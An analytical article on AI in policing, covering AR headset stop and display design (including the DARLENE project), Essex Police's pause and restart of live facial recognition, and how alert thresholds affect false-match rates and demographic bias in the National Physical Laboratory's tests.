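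Under the AI Act's stop requirement, a tool must halt in a safe state, but what counts as safe depends on the tool and on when it stops. Designers still have to work out what a safe state is for a headset that fails as an officer reaches a car window.

Besides a clear view, the officer needs a small, unmistakable sign that the system is off, because an empty display could also mean that the software has detected no danger. An officer who doesn't realise the headset has stopped scanning might approach an armed driver with less care than usual. The headset should also stay off until the officer restarts it, and should then show current information, not a backlog of alerts.

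For safety, a camera should normally keep recording if the display or the analysis fails, because the driver and the officer may both need the footage if they later disagree about what happened. The display and the camera therefore need separate switches. With a single button for both, an officer who only wanted an unobstructed view would also stop the recording, which the driver might need.

LFR has a simpler default because officers can go back to looking for people themselves, though they will probably miss some people on the watchlist. If the system fails after sending an alert, officers already approaching someone need to hear about the failure, since the operator in the van may no longer be able to check the match.

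### What happens when officers control a camera

The best field evidence on letting officers turn a tool on and off comes from body-worn cameras. About 62% of local US police departments have deployed them, according to a figure Brännström and colleagues cite. These cameras do not necessarily contain AI, but they raise the same question of whether officers should decide when a device is on.

In ten randomised experiments, body-worn cameras made no difference on average to how often police recorded using force, but force fell at some sites and rose at others. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016) sought to explain this variation in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*. They had planned in advance to examine officers' discretion over activating the cameras. They grouped the sites by how closely officers had followed the experimental protocol, and concluded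 that this discretion explained the increases in force.

This comparison is much weaker than the experiments it draws on, because the researchers randomised the use of cameras but not obedience to the protocol. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, a systematic review, notes that the protocol removed officers' discretion, but commanders at some of the ten agencies restored it, sometimes to a high degree. The sites that broke the protocol may therefore have differed in other ways. For example, a commander who is relaxed about camera rules might also be relaxed about force.

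Violence could also lead to recording, rather than the reverse, because an officer who is free to choose may turn the camera on when an encounter is becoming violent. And with only ten sites to divide into groups, one unusual agency could change the results considerably.

Other studies have mixed results. *What evidence supports the use of Body Worn Cameras in mental health*, a review that also covers policing, lists four studies in which cameras significantly reduced the use of force and two that reported slight reductions without saying whether they were significant. Another found a reduction only after controlling for compliant handcuffing. Huff and colleagues found a small but significant increase in force after officers activated their cameras. This would also be expected if officers start recording when trouble begins.

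How researchers define wearing a camera is also a problem. According to the systematic review, it could mean only having the device on one's uniform, whether or not it is running, and it remains unclear whether wearing the camera or activating it produces any effect. A study that puts all camera-wearing officers in one group cannot show the effect of turning the camera on or off.

The evidence is suggestive enough to justify firm rules about recording, but it gives little reason to make officers keep an AI display on. A recording is partly a check on the officer, and an officer who is about to break the rules has a reason to leave the camera off just when the person being stopped most needs it. A display is mainly meant to help the officer, who may be the best judge of when it gets in the way. An agency could make a camera start automatically when an officer draws a weapon, but this would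 miss encounters that go wrong in ways the designers had not foreseen.

### How Essex Police paused facial recognition and started again

An agency can withdraw a tool from every officer at once, or block it only for certain types of incident. Essex Police paused live facial recognition (LFR) completely. The force had used it since August 2024, with software from the Israeli firm Corsight, and had recorded one false alert in the first year. The system then produced three false alerts between 18 and 26 August 2025, and the force stopped deployments on the day of the third.

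Jennings, a detective superintendent who authorises the force's deployments, describes what went wrong:

- On 18 August, the watchlist included an image of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have refused. A thumbnail image had caused the false alert in October 2024, and the force had believed that reconfiguring the software would prevent a repeat.
- On 23 August, the match scored 55.19, just above the 55 needed for an alert. The person whom officers stopped looked much like the one in the photograph.
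- On 26 August, the photograph was a large file showing a missing child in profile. The match scored 75.46, and the person whom officers stopped again looked very similar.

Accounts of the reason for the pause differ. Jennings links it to the false alerts, but also lists it among the responses to a University of Cambridge study. That study found the software correctly recognised Black people on a watchlist more often than white people, and men more often than women. In Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, a spokesperson mentions only the potential bias. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. But the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*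 (2026) states that the force had paused before the audit, after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks.

The date suggests that the false alerts were the immediate trigger, although the bias finding may already have worried the force. No numerical limit seems to have required it to stop. Jennings counts four false alerts in about 2.6 million faces over 76 deployments, while national guidance accepts a rate of around 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update. Essex Police report only "more than 108,000 faces" for the same deployments, but this figure is hard to believe because the October 2024 deployment alone scanned 39,401. On either figure, the false alert rate was well below the national limit when the force stopped.

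In May 2025, Computer Weekly reported on an earlier equality assessment, obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, that experts called "incoherent". Deployments continued for another three months despite this criticism. The pause became public through the ICO's audit document in March 2026, almost seven months after it began.

During the pause, the force and its supplier changed the system so that it ignores live faces smaller than 60 pixels, up from 50, and rejects watchlist photographs with faces less than 100 pixels wide. Corsight also reported that it had reduced the bias. A second study, by the National Physical Laboratory, found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups at the force's alert setting. According to ecda, the local ethics committee advised the force not to ignore either study and to bring the two research teams together to find out why their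 results differed. The force took advice from the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, kept its setting and resumed deployments in April 2026.

The case for resuming has gaps. The new size limits should have blocked the image of 18 August and perhaps the one of 23 August, but probably not the third, where the problem seems to have been the angle or simply a resemblance. Essex Police nevertheless blame poor-quality images for all four false alerts. The bias fix is also hard to judge. Jennings dates the laboratory's testing to May 2025, before the pause, so it cannot confirm that later changes to the software worked. The assessment relies on the supplier's assurance for those changes.

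In 22 deployments since then, the system scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, leading to 57 arrests, with no false matches, according to a company announcement reported by Biometric Update. However, a list of 16 deployments published by Essex Police, apparently all from after the restart, includes one "incorrect intervention" on a day with no incorrect alerts. The list does not explain it, but officers may have stopped the wrong person after a correct alert. Changing the software's image settings would not prevent that.

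The force itself decided when to stop and restart, and the people its cameras scan had no formal part in either decision. Statewatch notes that no legislation specifically governs police use of live facial recognition in England. The government plans a bill that would create a single body for "independent advice and oversight", but it is unclear from that description whether the body could order a force to switch its cameras off.

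## Display settings chosen by the officer and displays that adapt by themselves

An off switch only controls whether a headset shows anything, and officers also want different things from it while it is on. An adaptable interface lets its user change the display, for example by hiding the map or moving text to the left of their view. An adaptive interface changes itself in response to data about the user or the surroundings. Most phones do both, since the owner picks the text size and the screen dims by itself in the dark.

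The officer controls the display of an adaptable headset within limits that the agency sets. An adaptive headset changes its display by itself, so much of that control passes to the people who wrote its rules, usually the provider. A driver stopped by the officer has no control over either kind of display, though what the officer sees may affect how the stop goes.

### What officers want to set for themselves

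Several Swedish officers in the headset study by Brännström and colleagues asked for adaptable features. One wanted information on the left side of their view because their right eye is dominant, and thought every user should have this option. Eye dominance differs between people but is fairly stable in any one person, so this request is easy to meet with a setting that each officer chooses once.

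Another officer wanted to be able to open more information about the car's owner. The headset might show only that the car is not stolen, and the officer would open the owner's details when they mattered. This would suit the officer who wanted to see nothing until they asked for it. But officers who don't know there is something worth opening could miss, for example, that the owner has attacked police before. A small mark could show that more information is available and how urgent it is, but officers would then see something they had not asked for.

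A third officer wanted to see only relevant information about the car, but somebody has to define "relevant". Whether the car is insured matters in a routine check but hardly matters if the driver is holding a gun, so the officer was in effect asking for a display that changes with the situation rather than a simple setting.

The information an officer needs also depends on their role. The contact officer, who talks to the driver, might want the driver's name and licence details, while the cover officer might want a warning that a rear door is opening. The researchers also divided the stop into eight stages, from sitting in the patrol car to standing face to face with the occupants, with separate versions for officers who walk to the car and officers who call the occupants to them. Two roles and eight stages make 16 possible displays, far too many to select by hand during a stop. For the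 drive, one Catalan officer suggested a simpler option, which was to put the screen in front of the officer in the passenger seat and let that officer operate it.

Brännström and colleagues appear to place personalisation by role in the highest of their three risk tiers, alongside facial recognition. That rating seems harsh if two officers select "contact" and "cover" themselves before they get out of the car. It makes more sense for the system they describe, which would assign the roles itself and so influence the officers' tactics. Either version could fail if the officers swapped roles during the stop, because each would then see the information meant for the other.

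### How DARLENE chooses what to show

The EU-funded project DARLENE built a police headset that adapts by itself. Karakostas, Valakou and colleagues (2024), in *A real-time wearable AR system for egocentric vision on the edge*, describe a prototype made up of see-through glasses with a camera, a small computer that the officer carries, and a band that records the heart's electrical signals. It runs for a little over an hour on its batteries. The developers had patrols and armed attacks in mind, for example at airports. In design workshops, 30 police officers, trainers and other police staff helped to list the requirements, one of which was that the headset should put the most crucial information first.

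The display has ten kinds of element, including maps, directions, live camera feeds, injury information and warnings about punches or kicks. One element identifies people and can show a name and criminal record sent by the command centre. It marks hostile people in red, suspects in orange, civilians in yellow and fellow officers in blue.

Each element comes in up to three levels of detail. The first level gives the bare minimum, the second adds graphics and takes up more room, and the third gives everything and may fill the whole screen. The software chooses among them in four steps:

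1. It gathers the context: the officer's stress level (estimated from the heart signals), experience and current task, and how crowded the place is. Image-recognition software adds the people and objects it has detected.
2. A set of rules gives each element a score at each level of detail. The score represents how much that version should improve the officer's situational awareness, meaning their grasp of what is going on around them.
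3. An optimiser looks for the combination of elements, levels and positions that adds most to situational awareness and still fits. It treats the screen as a grid, in which each element takes up a whole number of cells and may not cover another.
4. The glasses draw the result. A full update arrives every 25 frames, and in between the software only moves the outlines and labels to follow people and objects.

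Leaving aside where each element goes, the core of the third step is a multiple-choice knapsack problem. Element *e* at detail level *d* has score *s(e, d)* and takes up *a(e, d)* cells. The optimiser picks at most one level for each element so that the total score is as high as possible and the elements fit in the available space. The adaptation step takes about 3 of the 42 milliseconds between the camera capturing an image and the glasses displaying the result.

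The scores matter more than the speed, and they depend partly on human judgement. In *DARLENE*, Apostolakis, Dimitriou and colleagues (2022) report that police experts ranked the elements by importance for two tasks, patrolling and resolving an incident, and that the software uses the average ranking. Their account implies five experts, while Karakostas and colleagues mention a questionnaire given to ten officers. Either way, a small group helped decide what every future wearer would see. Apostolakis and colleagues also planned to take each officer's personal preferences into account, but Karakostas and colleagues do not list preferences among the inputs.

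The developers' main assumption is that a stressed officer needs less information. During a shooting, the headset would show only a few critical facts, such as where friends and enemies are, while an officer on a calm patrol would see more. This is plausible, since a crowded display is hard to read under pressure. But the software would also be removing information when a mistake would be most serious, and the officer may not know what it has removed.

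The optimiser can also choose only from what the cameras and software have detected. On a standard set of test images, the detection software scored 30.0 out of 100 for people but 2.9 for knives, its lowest score among the five classes tested. The score depends on both finding an object and tracing its outline accurately, so 2.9 does not mean that the software misses 97% of knives. But the software could easily miss a knife carried by a driver, and no layout could then show it to the officer.

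### A worked example

The following numbers are invented, and the display has only three elements, each with a brief and a full version. For each element, the optimiser can show one version or neither.

| Element | Brief version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon alert | 1 cell, value 6 | 3 cells, value 9 |
| Person details | 1 cell, value 3 | 3 cells, value 7 |
| Map | 2 cells, value 2 | 4 cells, value 5 |

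With six free cells, the best display shows the weapon alert and the person details in full and leaves out the map, for a total value of 16. Suppose two cells then become unavailable, perhaps because the stopped car fills more of the view and the software keeps that area clear. With four cells, the best display has a total value of 13. It keeps the full person details but cuts the weapon alert to a brief, single-cell version, which no officer chose.

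The optimiser allocates space by how much value each extra cell adds, so it expands the person details even though the weapon alert is still the most valuable element. Either expansion takes two cells, but expanding the person details adds 4 points, while expanding the weapon alert adds 3.

A small change in the scores would reverse this. If the full weapon alert were worth 11 instead of 9, the best four-cell display would show it in full beside brief person details, for a total of 14. A two-point difference in a score that experts had estimated months earlier could therefore determine whether an officer sees "weapon" or "handgun, right hand, driver's side".

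Ties could also make the display switch back and forth. With eight cells, two displays both reach 18. Both show full person details, but one has a full weapon alert and a small map, and the other has a brief weapon alert and a large map. A slight change in the stress reading could switch the officer from one to the other and back again. DARLENE's full updates come about once a second if the display keeps up with its 25-frame camera, so an officer who glanced away might look back and find the weapon alert a different size or in a different place.

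Calvary and Sahraoui, in *Contextual Adaptation of User Interfaces*, warn that such changes can disturb the user's thinking enough to outweigh the benefits of adapting. One remedy is to keep the current layout until a new one is better by a clear margin. The officer would sometimes have a slightly worse layout, but would know where to look.

The case for automatic adaptation is still strong, because people change tasks too often to keep adjusting their displays. *Context-Aware Online Adaptation of Mixed Reality Interfaces* makes this argument for everyday headset users and proposes a similar mix of rules and optimisation based on the wearer's mental workload, task and surroundings. The argument applies even more to police officers, who may need their hands for a torch, a radio or a weapon.

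### What 20 officers noticed

Karakostas and colleagues tested the display with 20 law enforcement officers, who watched videos of staged terrorist attacks. Each officer took part in four conditions: stressed or calm, with or without the headset's graphics in the video. The researchers used mental arithmetic to raise stress and relaxing videos to lower it, and varied the order of the conditions.

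The researchers measured situational awareness in two ways. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) questionnaire, officers rated their own understanding of the scene, the demands on their attention and how much attention they had to give. The score is understanding plus available attention minus demand, and ranges from −14 to 46. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), officers answered factual questions about the scene and were scored on the number of correct answers.

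| Average result | Stressed, with display | Stressed, without | Calm, with display | Calm, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated awareness (SART) | 23.3 | 17.9 | 21.0 | 18.2 |
| Correct answers (SAGAT) | 69.5% | 66.9% | 70.9% | 61.6% |

(The paper prints the first SART figure as 23.6, but its confidence interval and the reported 30% increase both fit 23.26.)

With the display, officers rated their own awareness higher and answered more questions correctly, whether they were stressed or calm. Their awareness ratings rose by 5.4 points under stress, almost twice the rise when they were calm. But their correct answers rose by only 2.6 percentage points under stress, compared with 9.2 when calm. Judging by the individual scores, each test probably had about 15 questions, so the gain under stress was less than half a question on average.

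This is worrying for a tool meant for dangerous situations, because officers may have gained more confidence than knowledge. An officer who feels well informed has less reason to look again at the driver's hands. But the pattern could have arisen because the headset showed less under stress, as its developers intended. Officers would then have had fewer details to recall, and the missing details might not have mattered. The test counted correct answers and did not measure whether officers would have made better decisions.

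The larger gain among calm officers is also hard to interpret. Without the display, calm officers answered 61.6% of questions correctly and stressed officers 66.9%, which is odd if stress makes a scene harder to follow. Perhaps the relaxing videos made officers less alert, or a little stress sharpened their attention. With the display, calm and stressed officers scored almost the same. Much of the 9-point gain therefore comes from the calm officers' unusually low score without the display.

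Karakostas and colleagues report no significance tests for these differences. The 95% confidence intervals for correct answers overlap in both comparisons, most of all under stress. Overlap does not rule out a real effect, particularly as the same officers took part in every condition, but a 2.6-point difference among 20 people could easily be chance.

The researchers also wanted to show that the headset did not add to officers' mental workload. Officers using it rated their workload at about 65 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, whether stressed or calm. Ratings in an earlier study of police shooting exercises ranged from 52 to 68, so the researchers concluded that the workload was generally in line with real police tasks. But the officers in the DARLENE test were watching videos, and it is not reassuring that this took as much mental effort as a shooting exercise. The published comparison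 also leaves out the same officers' workload without the display, which would show whether the display had added to it.

Officers rated the system about 5 out of 7 for meeting their needs and being easy to use. That is a decent score for a prototype, especially since they had little training on it. Opinions varied widely, though, and at least one stressed officer gave it the lowest possible mark for ease of use.

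The biggest unanswered question is whether adaptation itself helps, because the test compared an adaptive display with no display. A fixed display showing only a weapon alert might have done just as well. Researchers would need to compare an adaptive display with a fixed one and with one that officers had set up themselves. Staged vehicle stops would suit this better than videos, because researchers could measure how quickly officers noticed a knife and how often they gave an unnecessary order.

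In an earlier review, Apostolakis and colleagues showed a range of scenarios to five police experts and five user-experience specialists, and all ten agreed that the elements the software had chosen to display were necessary and appropriate. This is a useful check for obvious errors, but the police experts had also supplied the rankings behind the choices, so they were partly judging their own advice. They also had time to study each scenario, which an officer at a car window would not have.

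The project later demonstrated the prototype to police officers in two simulations. In one, at an airport, officers looked for suspicious objects and injured people. *AI glasses to support fight against crime*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service, reports that the headset helped security teams exchange accurate information. Apostolakis and colleagues had proposed a more demanding measure of success: whether officers detected and dealt with incidents faster. The 2024 test did not measure either.

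### Experienced officers may need less

Enthusiasm about police headsets came before the evidence. Apostolakis and colleagues cite a 2003 FBI publication in which Cowper and Buerger estimated that one officer with augmented reality could do the work of three without it. DARLENE's results do not show a gain close to that size.

*Dangerous or Desirable*, a 2020 study by Engelbrecht and Lukosch, examined augmented reality for mobile hotspot policing, in which officers patrol places with a lot of crime. It found that the added information was redundant for experienced officers and harmed awareness on site. DARLENE's developers found the opposite with their videos.

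The two findings are compatible. Someone watching a video only has to watch, while a patrolling officer also has to walk, talk to people and look for trouble outside the camera's view. Officers who know an area well may also have little use for labels on things they can already see. The officers who watched DARLENE's videos saw staged attacks by strangers, where a red outline could give them new information.

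Brännström and colleagues also describe a 2011 study by Nilsson and colleagues, in which rescue workers, police and soldiers used augmented reality to manage a crisis together. Users liked the system and reported performing better with it than with their usual tools. Sharing a picture of a large incident is quite different from checking on one driver, so a headset might be worth having for the first job but not the second.

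DARLENE's software takes the officer's experience as an input, so it could in principle respond to Engelbrecht and Lukosch's finding by showing less to veterans. But years of service are a crude measure of what an officer knows. An officer with 20 years in one town may know nothing about the next, and a recruit may have grown up on the street they are patrolling. If officers can turn labels off by hand, the software does not have to estimate what they know. And if any bright object in view distracts the officer, a smaller label will reduce the distraction but not remove it.

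### What the headset learns about the officer

A display that adapts to an officer's stress has to monitor the officer. Brännström and colleagues put stress indicators and wearable sensors in their highest risk tier, so DARLENE's method would fall in that tier even if it only removed clutter from the display.

The readings may be wrong. Brännström and colleagues cite a 2020 RAND report that found wearable sensors such as fitness trackers were not yet accurate or precise enough for police use. DARLENE records electrical signals from the heart, which should be better than a basic fitness tracker, but running also raises the heart rate, so an officer who had just sprinted to the car could lose half of the display without being frightened. Apostolakis and colleagues included a motion sensor in the design, which might help the software tell running from fear. An officer who stayed outwardly and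 physically calm in great danger might instead get a full screen of text.

The stress data can also be used beyond the officer's own display. DARLENE can show officers a colleague's physical condition, based on body sensors, beside the colleague's blue outline. Apostolakis and colleagues also considered using stress readings to decide which officers should get more capacity on the mobile network. Both uses could help an officer in trouble, but they send information about the officer's body to other people and systems. An officer may reasonably worry about who else will see it, such as a supervisor who might take a high reading as a sign that someone is unfit for the job.

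Apostolakis and colleagues argue that adaptive displays should consider officers' age and gender, partly because men and women may cope with stress differently. Any such difference would be a poor guide to an individual officer. A rule that gave women a simpler display on that basis would deny some of them information that their male colleagues received, without giving them a choice.

A button marked "less" would avoid most of these problems. It would need no heart data and would work the same way for everyone. But officers may be too busy to press it, or may not realise how stressed they are. The sensor is worth its intrusion only if it detects overload better than the officer does, and the test with 20 officers did not examine that.

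### When two officers see different things

Suppose a contact officer is calm and sees a driver's name and a note that he has no criminal record. The cover officer's stress reading is high, so the cover officer's headset has removed the text and shows only an orange outline marking a suspect. The driver reaches for his glove box, and the cover officer draws a gun. Both headsets have worked as designed, but only one officer has seen the reassuring information. This case is invented, but DARLENE's design makes it possible, because officers at the same scene can differ in stress and experience.

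An adaptive display can therefore harm the driver even if everything it shows is correct. Police experts helped set its scores, which measure how much each element helps the officer's awareness. If the display keeps threats and drops context when the officer is under stress, it could omit that the driver is injured or that the criminal record belongs to the vehicle's owner, leaving the officer with the most alarming information.

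It also makes the stop harder to reconstruct later. If the driver complains, investigators will want to know what the cover officer knew, but the camera footage records the scene without the graphics the officer saw on top of it. A list of what the software detected would not be enough either. Karakostas and colleagues show examples in which the software detects people but hides the labels from the wearer to reduce clutter. In one sequence, it leaves a person unmarked because that person "is of no interest yet". A lawyer who had only the list might wrongly conclude that the officer had seen a warning.

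A useful record would contain what each headset displayed, when, and at what level of detail. It would also need the stress reading and the scores to explain why the display changed. DARLENE already sends most of the layout information to the glasses in its regular updates, so saving it should not be difficult. But Apostolakis and colleagues present limited data storage as one of the project's main privacy protections. An agency would have to decide how much of that protection to give up, for both officers and the people in front of them, to have evidence when a stop goes wrong.

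During the stop, the officers need to know that their displays differ. They could say aloud what they see, as officers already do with hazards, or the headsets could show both officers the same core information. DARLENE's display counts all the people and objects detected on screen. If it also showed how many labels the software had hidden, an officer would at least know that the display was incomplete.

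### Letting officers set the limits

Designers can combine manual and automatic adjustment, for instance by having the software suggest a new layout and ask the user to approve it. That could suit an investigator at a desk or a pilot on a long flight. During a traffic stop, a request for approval would be another distraction, so officers need to make most of their choices before they get out of the car.

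The system could let an officer fix certain elements of the display. In the worked example, an officer could require a full weapon alert whenever there is a weapon to report. With four cells, the optimiser would then have room for only brief person details, and the total value would fall from 13 to 12 on a scale that someone else set. In return, the officer would always see the weapon alert in the same form. An officer could also set a maximum number of elements, choose a side of the view, or freeze the layout from the moment they open the car door.

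Fixed elements take up space, so fixing too many would clutter the display again. The agency would probably also want to set some limits. It might, for example, prevent officers from hiding weapon alerts or require both officers at a stop to use the same basic layout. Officers who often change cars and partners would need their settings to carry over from one headset to another.

The agency could also reserve a cell for information that protects the driver. It might require the headset to keep showing that a driver is deaf, that a criminal record belongs to the car's owner, or that a match is unconfirmed, however stressed the officer was. In the example, reserving one of the four cells would leave three. The optimiser could then show either a full weapon alert or brief versions of the weapon alert and person details, since both options are worth 9. The agency would have to choose between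 them in advance and test whether officers noticed the protected message.

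## Alert thresholds, confidence scores and explanations

A display can only show the alerts its software produces, and the number of alerts depends largely on a threshold. In live facial recognition, the software turns each face in the camera feed into a set of numbers, compares these with the numbers for every photograph on the watchlist, and gives each pair a similarity score. Officers receive an alert with the matching photograph only if a passer-by's best score reaches the threshold, so they don't see matches that fall just short.

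An agency can change the threshold in the settings, but lowering it sends officers towards more people who are not on the watchlist, and those people have no say in the setting. Changing the text size on a screen, by contrast, affects only the officer reading it.

### How often an alert is right

Two rates describe how a system performs at a given threshold. The true-positive identification rate (TPIR) measures how often the software finds people it should find, and the false-positive identification rate (FPIR) measures how often it raises an alert for people it should ignore:

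- TPIR = correct matches ÷ passes by people who are on the watchlist
- FPIR = false alerts ÷ passes by people who are not on the watchlist

Lowering the alert threshold raises both the proportion of wanted people the system finds and the rate of false alerts. To improve one rate without worsening the other, an agency has to change something else, for example by using better software, clearer photographs or a shorter watchlist.

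Suppose 100,000 people walk past a camera and 50 of them are on the watchlist. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Setting | TPIR | FPIR | True alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 45 | about 10 | 82% |
| Loose | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | about 48 | about 100 | 32% |

The loose setting finds two or three more wanted people and produces about 90 more false alerts, or 36 for each extra person found. That might be worth it for a watchlist of murder suspects or missing children, but hardly for one of people with unpaid fines. Either way, other people are subjected to the extra stops that come with the police's extra arrests.

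The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how many of the people walking past are on the watchlist. If only five of the 100,000 people were on it, the strict setting would produce four or five true alerts and the same ten false ones, so only about 31% would be correct. An officer who had learned to trust the system at a busy station could trust it far too much in a quiet suburb, even at the same threshold.

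The loose setting is right at the national guidance limit of 1 in 1,000, yet two-thirds of its alerts are wrong. The limit caps each passer-by's risk of a false alert, not the share of alerts that are false.

A longer watchlist also produces more false alerts, because each added photograph is another chance of a lookalike. When false alerts are rare, a force that makes its watchlist ten times as long without changing the threshold will get about ten times as many of them, while the true-positive rate hardly changes.

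### What happened when the laboratory changed the threshold

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested software from Corsight, Essex Police's supplier. It used video from summer 2022, when 401 people from extras agencies and the police cadets walked among ordinary crowds past police cameras in London and Cardiff, usually ten times each, for a total of almost 4,000 walks.

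The laboratory ran the video against a watchlist of about 180,000 custody photographs. It added a photograph of each participant to the list to measure the true-positive rate, and left those photographs out to measure false alerts, so that any match to a participant had to be wrong. The laboratory also estimated both rates for shorter watchlists, because few forces would use one this long.

The last column of the table applies these results to the invented crowd of 100,000 people, 50 of them wanted.

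| Threshold | TPIR | False alerts in the test | Estimated FPIR with 18,000 photographs | Alerts that would be right in the invented crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1 in 830 | 28% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 | 47% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 | 72% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 | 90% |

Raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the rate of false alerts. At a threshold of 63 there were no false alerts, but the software missed 17% of the people it should have found. Essex Police use 55. On these figures, raising it to 60 would avoid about 12 false alerts and miss only one or two more of the 50 wanted people, which makes 60 look attractive. But the estimates for 55 and 60 are rough because they are based on seven and two false alerts respectively.

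The true-positive rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary police use. Each participant's reference photograph was a clear, custody-style picture taken on the same day as the walk, and the organisers had asked people not to look down at their phones while approaching the camera. A real watchlist might contain a five-year-old photograph of someone who does not want to be seen. Even under the test conditions, the rate at threshold 55 varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

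Three participants set off all seven false alerts at threshold 55, and the group averages imply that one Black woman set off five of them, on about half of her walks. Most people face almost no risk of a false alert, but someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist can set one off repeatedly. A shorter watchlist makes it less likely that a passer-by has a lookalike on it, but it does little for someone whose lookalike is still there.

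### Who gets the false alerts

The differences between groups were largest at low thresholds. These rates are for the full list of 180,000 photographs.

| Group | TPIR at 55 | FPIR at 40 | FPIR at 50 | FPIR at 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 89.2% | 4.34% | 0% | 0% |
| Asian men | 92.4% | 2.00% | 0.44% | 0.22% |
| Black women | 87.8% | 10.24% | 2.67% | 0.83% |
| Black men | 94.3% | 3.14% | 0.59% | 0.20% |
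| White women | 88.8% | 0.24% | 0% | 0% |
| White men | 86.5% | 0.35% | 0% | 0% |

At an alert threshold of 40, Black women set off false alerts about 40 times as often as white women. At 55, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, and the laboratory judged the software equitable at that setting. The laboratory counts a significant difference between groups against a system only if it has real consequences for the people affected. It assessed this partly by checking whether the worst-affected group had a false-positive rate above 1 in 1,000.

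Whether the software passes a fairness test depends on the size of the watchlist as well as the alert threshold. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory considered the software inequitable with a watchlist of 18,000 photographs but equitable with one of 1,800. With the larger watchlist, Black women would face a false alert about once in every 375 times they passed the camera. A police force's claim that its software passed a fairness test is therefore of little use unless the force also gives the threshold and the watchlist size.

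The test found no proof of bias at a threshold of 55, but this is only weak evidence that the software is unbiased. Seven false alerts from three people could have revealed only a very large difference between the six groups, and the laboratory acknowledges that there were too few to show one. Black women had the highest false alert rate at every threshold in its results that produced any false alerts. Scaled down to 18,000 photographs, their rate at 55 would be about 1 in 1,200, just inside the limit, although this estimate depends on one woman.

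The results for finding people on the watchlist suggest that the apparent conflict with the University of Cambridge study in Essex may be less about what the software does than about whether the differences are large enough to be sure of. At a threshold of 55, the software in the laboratory's tests found an average of 91% of Black people and 88% of white people, and 90% of men and 88% of women. These gaps are in the same direction as Cambridge's, but chance could account for both of the laboratory's gaps. More of the Black participants also came on the day when the cameras performed best.

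### A stricter threshold that lasted a month

The Police National Database is a shared intelligence system that includes about 19 million custody photographs. Officers use it for retrospective facial recognition, in which they upload an image of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV or a phone, and the software lists the most similar photographs. The police can limit the number of results and set a threshold below which no photograph appears. UK forces and other agencies run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025).

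A false match in such a search directly affects someone whose photograph is in the database, not the unknown person in the image. The person wrongly matched may become a suspect in a crime they had nothing to do with. They have not walked past a camera and cannot avoid the search by taking another street.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested Cognitec's facial recognition software on photographs of 401 people. The test included 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 photographs and 3,914 for people who were not. With no threshold set, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the searches where that person was present. But without one, it also returns candidates when the person is absent, and all of those are wrong.

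| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white people | FPIR, Asian people | FPIR, Black people | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

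At a threshold of 0.80, the false-positive rate was about 0.1% for white women and almost 100 times higher for Black women. The ratio fell to about five at 0.70, but only because false matches became common for everyone. At 0.80, people in their twenties had a false-positive rate of 5.2%, compared with 0.1% for people aged 42 or over.

The strictest setting removed the false matches but created another difference between ethnic groups. At 0.90, the software found 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people who were in the database. A missed match may help a guilty person, but it can also fail a victim or leave a dead person unidentified, since the police also use these searches to identify missing and deceased people.

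*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025) reports, based on documents seen by the journalists, that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Its documents show that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

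The forces' complaint deserves a serious answer. At 25,000 searches a month, this loss would mean about 10,500 fewer searches with any lead. Some of the lost leads would have been correct, including some about serious crimes.

But a potential match may be wrong. In the laboratory, moving from the loosest threshold in the table to the strictest lost only about 8% of the correct matches. The drop in real searches was much bigger, so they must differ from the test in at least one of two ways. First, real images may be much worse, so that correct matches get low scores and disappear at a strict setting. The laboratory used mostly sharp, well-framed photographs. Bot Mutiny reports that police inspectors later found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces. Second, many of the earlier leads may have been wrong. The national database has over 100 times as many photographs as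 the test database, which gives every search far more chances to find a lookalike.

If the matches were lost mainly because of poor images, the strict threshold was excluding real suspects, but if they were mainly false leads, it was working as intended. The police could have found out by checking how many of a sample of the lost matches had led to the right person. The share of searches with a potential match, which is the figure that reached the public, cannot show which explanation is right.

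A threshold can also make errors rarer for everyone while concentrating those that remain on fewer groups. The laboratory estimated who the top false candidates would be if the people in the searches matched the ethnic and gender profile of arrests. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests. They were 4% of the false candidates with no threshold and 9% with a threshold of 0.70, even though the threshold reduced the number of searches with a false candidate by 87%. The laboratory's figures imply that the threshold cut false candidates by about 92% for white men but only about 71% for Black women, so the relative gap between the two groups widened even though both had fewer errors.

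### The Home Office's reply

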